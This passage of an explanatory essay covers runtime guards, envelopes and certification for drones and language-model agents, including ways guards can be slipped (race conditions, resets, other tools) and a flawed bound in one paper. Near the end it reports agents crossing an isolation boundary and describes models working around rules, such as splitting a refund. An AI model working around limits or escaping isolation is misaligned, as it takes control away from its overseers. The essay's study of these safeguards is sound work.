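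Real tests may then show that the two probabilities differ, so the engineers return to the model and calculate the result for each combination. They might permit flights only where *p*₁ is at most 15%. A suburb could meet this limit while a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal, could not. The company could improve the radio, pay for more signal towers or stay out of the city. If the city has rooftops where the drone can land safely, the drone can avoid incidents whatever the two probabilities are, but it may have to wait there a long time, so the engineers have to add the battery to the model.

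The example shows how a calculation can set a limit and new evidence can change it, but the method is far from meeting aviation's numerical requirements. A 93% success rate means up to seven failed deliveries in 100, though a failure could be a collision or a parcel that never arrives. If the drone crosses ten intersections with a 15% risk of losing its connection at each, it makes at least one forced landing on about 80% of trips. The model contains one robot on a grid of streets and no pedestrians.

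Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal to FDA drug approval, which first allows limited use under careful supervision and later wider use. They acknowledge that the procedures can't transfer directly to software. One important difference is that a company may retrain its network between stages, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same between trials.

Gradual approval also exposes people to risk before the evidence is complete, as bootstrapping does with a new aircraft. Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians under a delivery drone usually haven't consented to that risk. The authority needs enough staff to follow every revision, and it must be willing to withdraw permission from a service that many people already use. Bakirtzis and colleagues admit that their guarantees may rest on wrong assumptions, and they rely on continued testing to find the errors. If an error causes only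 rare failures, finding it could take longer than the system remains in service.

The proposal is most convincing when only one thing changes at a time. An authority could let a frozen network fly in more places as its record grows, and treat a retrained network as a new product that starts again where a mistake would do the least harm.

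## Setting limits for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) write in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies in regulated industries have no standard for such agents comparable to DO-178C, which covers airborne software.

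The basic idea of a guard also works well for language-model agents. A language model only produces text, and nothing happens until other software acts on it. A short program can inspect every request before that happens without examining the model, much as the monitor does in Simplex. Deciding what the program should check is harder.

### Writing an agent's envelope

Tuan and Sanyal divide an agent's envelope into permitted actions, subject areas, invariants that must always hold, regulations, and a level of autonomy. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file reports with the authorities, or pass a case to a person, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. Its autonomy level is the third of four, so it acts alone within its limits and passes a case to a person when its confidence is low.

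A list of permitted tools is easy to enforce, and so are limits on which records the agent can open and how much it can spend. Some invariants cover a sequence of actions, such as "always verify identity before account access", so the guard needs memory to enforce them. In this example, it records whether the customer's identity check has succeeded and blocks account access until it has.

Another invariant in the example is that the agent must never tell customers it has reported them as suspicious. No program can recognise every sentence that would give this away. The company could instead bar the agent from sending customers any messages. This rule forbids more than it needs to, but a program can check it exactly. Waymo made a similar change when it replaced a limit on closed lanes with one on whole freeways.

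Rules that require an action cause a different problem. Tuan and Sanyal write one of them as

$$\Box\,(\text{amount}>10{,}000\ \Rightarrow\ \Diamond\,\text{file report})$$

which means that whenever a transaction exceeds 10,000 dollars, the agent eventually files a report. However long a monitor waits, the agent could still file tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish a violation. A deadline solves this. But a guard that can block a forbidden request still can't make a model produce a required one, so the company needs a separate program or a person to file the report if the agent doesn't.

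The envelope also has to define when a person takes over. Some triggers are exact, such as an amount above a limit or a second failed identity check. Low confidence is a weaker trigger, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a request is unfamiliar, just as a camera network can when there is glare.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to 100 dollars, and a guard in front of the payment service blocks any larger refund. This limit holds whatever the customer writes or the model concludes. But the guard doesn't limit the total, so the agent could still issue 50 refunds of 90 dollars and lose the shop 4,500 dollars.

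To limit the total, the guard keeps a running sum *S* of the day's refunds. It accepts a new refund *r* only if

$$r\le 100\quad\text{and}\quad S+r\le 1{,}000$$

and then adds *r* to *S*. If the sum was within the limit before a refund, it is still within the limit afterwards, so it never exceeds 1,000 dollars. Eleven refunds of 90 dollars pass and the twelfth doesn't. The proof has the same form as the one for the drone and its fence, and it doesn't depend on the model at all.

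Whether the limit holds depends on how the shop builds the guard. Suppose two copies of the agent run at once when *S* is 900, and each requests 90 dollars. If the guard handles both requests before it updates the sum, it approves both and the total reaches 1,080 dollars, which exceeds the 1,000-dollar limit. The guard must therefore check the limit and update the sum in one indivisible step. If the sum resets at midnight, the agent can pay out 1,000 dollars just before and another 1,000 just after, which a rolling 24-hour window would prevent. The limit also covers only the refund tool, so an agent that can issue vouchers or change prices can still give money away by those means.

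| Limit | How the guard checks it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| at most 100 dollars per refund | compares one number | how many refunds the agent issues |
| at most 1,000 dollars in 24 hours | compares a running total | who receives them |
| one refund per order, never above its price | looks up the order | whether the complaint is true |
| only deserving customers | no exact check | errors of judgement |

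For the last row, the shop can only use substitutes. It might require that the courier has no record of delivery, but that record may be wrong if the parcel went to a neighbour's house. A second language model could also judge the complaint. Measuring how often its judgments match those of the shop's staff would give a statistical guarantee at best, and only if the staff agree with each other about who deserves a refund.

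Even if the agent's judgement fails completely for a day, the exact limits keep the shop's refund losses to at most 1,000 dollars. But no row of the table protects a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

### Checking a decision against other evidence

A decision about where to search for a missing person also has no exact check. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes search drones that plan with language models. When a drone finds something, such as a pair of broken glasses, the models describe it, judge whether it belongs to the missing person and propose areas to search. The plan might keep the drone inside its permitted airspace but still send it to the wrong area. A cognition envelope is a guard that checks the content of such a decision against outside evidence.

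This guard has its own map of where the lost person might be. For each cell, it multiplies two weights. One reflects whether the person could have walked there in the time available, given slopes and rivers. The other reflects how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract lost people. The guard then compares the proposed area with all the others, using its rank and the ratio of its score to the best score. It accepts the plan if both are high enough. If at least one reaches a lower threshold, a human reviews the plan. Otherwise, the guard rejects it. A separate check limits flight time and battery use.

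The thresholds fall as the guard's map becomes less certain. Suppose the required ratio falls linearly from 0.6 when the map is certain to 0.2 when uncertainty is at its maximum. A high-ranking area with a ratio of 0.4 then passes when uncertainty is at 75% of its maximum, but not at 25%. This makes sense for a search, because the drone has to look somewhere. A guard against physical harm should instead become stricter as uncertainty grows.

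Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the design on many variations of ten written search scenarios, half of them based on real searches. The table shows the results before the guard added the new clue to its map.

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| far from where the person was last seen | 26% | 30% | 44% |

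The guard clearly treats plausible and implausible places differently, but the percentages measure only how often it accepted the planner's proposals, not how often those proposals would have led to the missing person.

Adding the clue to the map raised acceptance in both groups but made the guard less independent of the language model, because the guard updates its map when the model rates a clue as at least moderately relevant. If the model mistakes a stranger's glove for the missing child's, the guard raises the probability around the glove and becomes more likely to approve a search there. In the tests, the model rejected all ten irrelevant clues, but ten trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that the guard and the model may share evidence, and suggest monitoring the quality of that evidence too.

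### Combining checks made at different times

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and leave residents alone during rest periods.

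Each layer of control over the robot guarantees the conditions that the next layer assumes. Before the robot moves, a user layer compares its plan with the instructions and the home's policies, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. An operational layer then uses sensor data to check whether conditions are inside the operational design domain, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. It also sets the robot's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and how long it may act before the next checkpoint. While the robot moves, a functional layer stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

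If *U*, *O* and *F* are the events that the three layers meet their guarantees, the chance that all of them do is

$$\Pr(\text{safe})=\Pr(U)\,\Pr(O\mid U)\,\Pr(F\mid U,O)$$

Multiplying illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 gives 85.7%. If a developer knows only each layer's overall success rate, the sum of the three rates minus 2 is a lower bound on the probability that all three layers succeed. For rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, that bound is 77%.

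Both results are theorems, but they hold for any three events and contain no information about robots. Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It adds the rates at which each pair of layers fails together and presents the result as a better lower bound. Suppose all three layers rely on the same language model and fail together in 10% of cases, and never separately. The formula gives

$$3\times0.9-2+3\times0.1=1$$

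or 100% safety, when the true figure is 90%. In the paper's own example, this "lower bound" is 83.0%, while an exact formula gives 82.6%. The chain of probabilities above is also exact, yet it gives 85.7% for the same robot, so the illustrative inputs contradict each other.

Three layers are provably the minimum only under the paper's own requirements. Authorisation must come before any observation of the world, conditions must be checked after that observation, and movement must be checked while it happens. These requirements call for three stages, although one program could perform them in turn. The third stage suits a robot better than a refund agent, which has no movement to control.

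Bensalem and colleagues take their probabilities from tests of other systems and call the bounds a "certification target rather than deployable certificates". Real estimates would be hard to get. Each step an agent takes depends on the text before it, so the steps aren't independent trials, and a new model would need new estimates.

### Certifying an agent before use

Tuan and Sanyal want agents to earn a certificate in simulation before companies deploy them. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's permission, and the system blocks any agent that scores lower. The certificate expires, and it applies only to one exact version of the code, the model and the rulebook.

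This verdict fits badly with the idea of an invariant. An agent that passes 96 of 100 scenarios is approved even if one of its four failures was telling a customer about a secret report. A stricter scheme would reject an agent for breaking any invariant, though 100 scenarios without a violation would still be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

The scenarios come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and regulations. In a pilot study, tests generated this way covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented types of user. Asking a language model directly for tests covered about 41%, which was not significantly different statistically from the ontology method. The framework requires 95% coverage. When researchers tested agents with deliberate faults, the ontology's scenarios exposed 40% of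 the faults, the lowest share of the four methods, though with only 25 faults this may be chance. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate.

Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and one author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged all the results and also wrote the scenarios for the main experiment. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all this and ask for independent reviewers.

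Their most persuasive evidence comes from a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screening new customers missed two matches with the United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulation tests then found the faulty rule. Even a limit as clear as "Never accept a customer on the sanctions list" depends on the guard recognising the name, just as a car's guard has to recognise a pedestrian.

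The next table separates what the three proposals prove, require and measure.

| Proposal | Theorems | Design requirements | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition envelope (Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues) | none | implausible or costly searches need review | acceptance rates and clue judgements in written scenarios |
| Three layers (Bensalem and colleagues) | general probability rules; three stages, given the paper's requirements | each layer guarantees what the next assumes | none of its own |
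| Enterprise envelope (Tuan and Sanyal) | none | 95% coverage, expiry, a certificate for one version, stricter tests for more autonomy | coverage and fault detection in a pilot |

None of them proves that a working agent stays inside its envelope, but the refund guard has such a proof because its limit is simple.

### What a vehicle has and an agent lacks

A drone's guard can calculate where the drone will be at the next check and whether it could still stop. The refund guard can make a similar calculation because it keeps the accounts itself and each refund changes the total by a known amount. But no equation predicts how a customer will react to an email, or what a supplier's software will do when the agent cancels an order. Guaranteed Safe AI would need a world model that covers both. Without one, an exact guarantee can cover the requests an agent sends, but not most of their consequences.

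Those consequences pass through systems that belong to other people. If the payment service doesn't answer a refund request, the guard can't determine whether the customer received the money, and sending the request again may pay them twice. To be safe, the guard can count the refund as paid until the service confirms that the refund failed. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw a system's boundary too narrowly, and that AI which uses natural language becomes more deeply embedded among people and organisations than its designers may expect. Their warning supports Zheng and colleagues' argument for assuring the whole system instead of the model.

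Several agents together can also do things that none of them can do alone. Tuan and Sanyal suggest, for future work, that a team's envelope could be the overlap of its members' envelopes. But if one agent may read customer records and another may send emails, the overlap permits neither action, yet the pair can still email the records to a stranger. A guard for the team has to track data as it passes between agents. Bensalem and colleagues' layers don't yet cover messages between agents either.

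An agent often cannot stop safely in the middle of a task. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt, but an agent that halts while moving a company's records to a new database may leave them split between the old database and the new one. Engineers can sometimes make stopping safe by keeping the old database until the copy is complete, or by holding each email for ten minutes before sending it. The refund agent can safely stop paying and leave the remaining customers to the staff. An agent that decides which patients a hospital sees first cannot stop safely, because patients may get worse while they wait.

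### Rules for the model's own behaviour

Where no exact check exists, developers can try to train the model to respect the limits. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, takes this approach. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The code is supposed to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 on, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

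For the refund agent, this would mean telling a customer that it can't pay 180 dollars, instead of sending 90 dollars twice. The shop's limit of one refund per order would block the second payment anyway, but the document would also apply to workarounds that nobody had thought of. It describes how the agent should behave but cannot stop a request on its way to the payment service, and only testing can show how often a model complies.

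Enforced limits can also fail if the software around the agent doesn't work as its designers assume. In July 2026, OpenAI agents crossed a boundary meant to isolate them, as the evaluator METR reported in August. Sha's requirement that faults in the complex software be unable to corrupt the guard therefore applies to agents as well. The shop should keep the refund total on a system the agent has no permission to change.
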